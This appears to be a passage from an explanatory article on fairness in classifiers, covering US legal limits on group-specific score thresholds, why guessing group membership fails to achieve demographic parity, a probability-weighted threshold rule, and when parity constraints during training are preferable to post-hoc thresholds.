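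The law may rule out separate thresholds for different groups. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to use different cutoff scores on employment-related tests because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. This ban probably covers separate thresholds on a hiring score. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits lenders from discriminating on grounds that include race and sex, so separate thresholds for loans would face a similar objection. Whether an organisation may use the protected attribute in training but not for decisions is a different legal question.

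Many organisations don't record the attribute. Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues (2026) report in *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* that guessing each person's group and applying that group's threshold generally fails to achieve parity. They studied numerical predictions, but the same problem can occur with decisions. Suppose 70 of 100 people in group a and 30 of 100 in group b are qualified, the classifier identifies them all correctly, and the guess about group is right for 80% of people, whether or not they are qualified. Accepting half of each guessed group closes the gap in acceptance rates between the guessed groups. The gap between the true groups falls only from 0.40 to 0.21, because members of a are still more likely to be qualified within each guessed group.

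A better method uses the probability of belonging to each group instead of a guess. Let q now depend on the features alone, and define

Δ = P(a given the features)/p_a − P(b given the features)/p_b.

The parity gap is the average of Δ over everyone, with rejected people counted as zero. The best rule therefore accepts a person when q exceeds ½ + tΔ/2. If the features reveal the group, this rule reduces to the two thresholds above. Generali Lince and colleagues use the same quantity Δ to find the best numerical predictions when the attribute is missing.

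People with identical features now receive the same decision, unless they are exactly at the threshold. But the rule still favours people whose features are typical of group b, including members of a who share them. A model trained under a parity constraint without access to the attribute has to do much the same to be as accurate as possible. Such a model therefore still treats people according to group, but it infers the group from their features instead of using a record of it.

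Errors in the group probabilities also affect the parity gap. In the guarantee by Chzhen and colleagues, these errors add a term to the bound on the constraint violation, and using more unlabelled data to set the thresholds does not reduce that term. The term nearly disappears when the attribute is available for every decision, because the method then has to estimate only the groups' shares of the population.

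### When to enforce parity during training

Training-time enforcement is easiest to justify when an organisation is allowed to use the attribute in training but not for decisions, and has no reliable way to estimate group probabilities. It is also useful if other systems will reuse the classifier's internal layers, since adjusting thresholds after training does not change those layers.

A constraint may also help when the model is too simple to estimate q well. Suppose experience predicts success only in the larger group, but a linear model gives it the same weight in both. Thresholds can equalise the acceptance rates but can't correct the ranking within the smaller group. Constrained training can change the weights and might find a better compromise, but a more flexible model, or a separate one for each group, would fix the cause more directly. Cruz and Hardt acknowledge that thresholds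 on an accurate model are not optimal in some constructed cases, although they found no such cases in their data.

For a tabular task where the group attribute is available and lawful to use, a well-tuned ordinary model with group thresholds is the natural first choice. A user who prefers constrained training can easily test it against an ordinary model with the best group thresholds, comparing the two at the same parity gap over several seeds.
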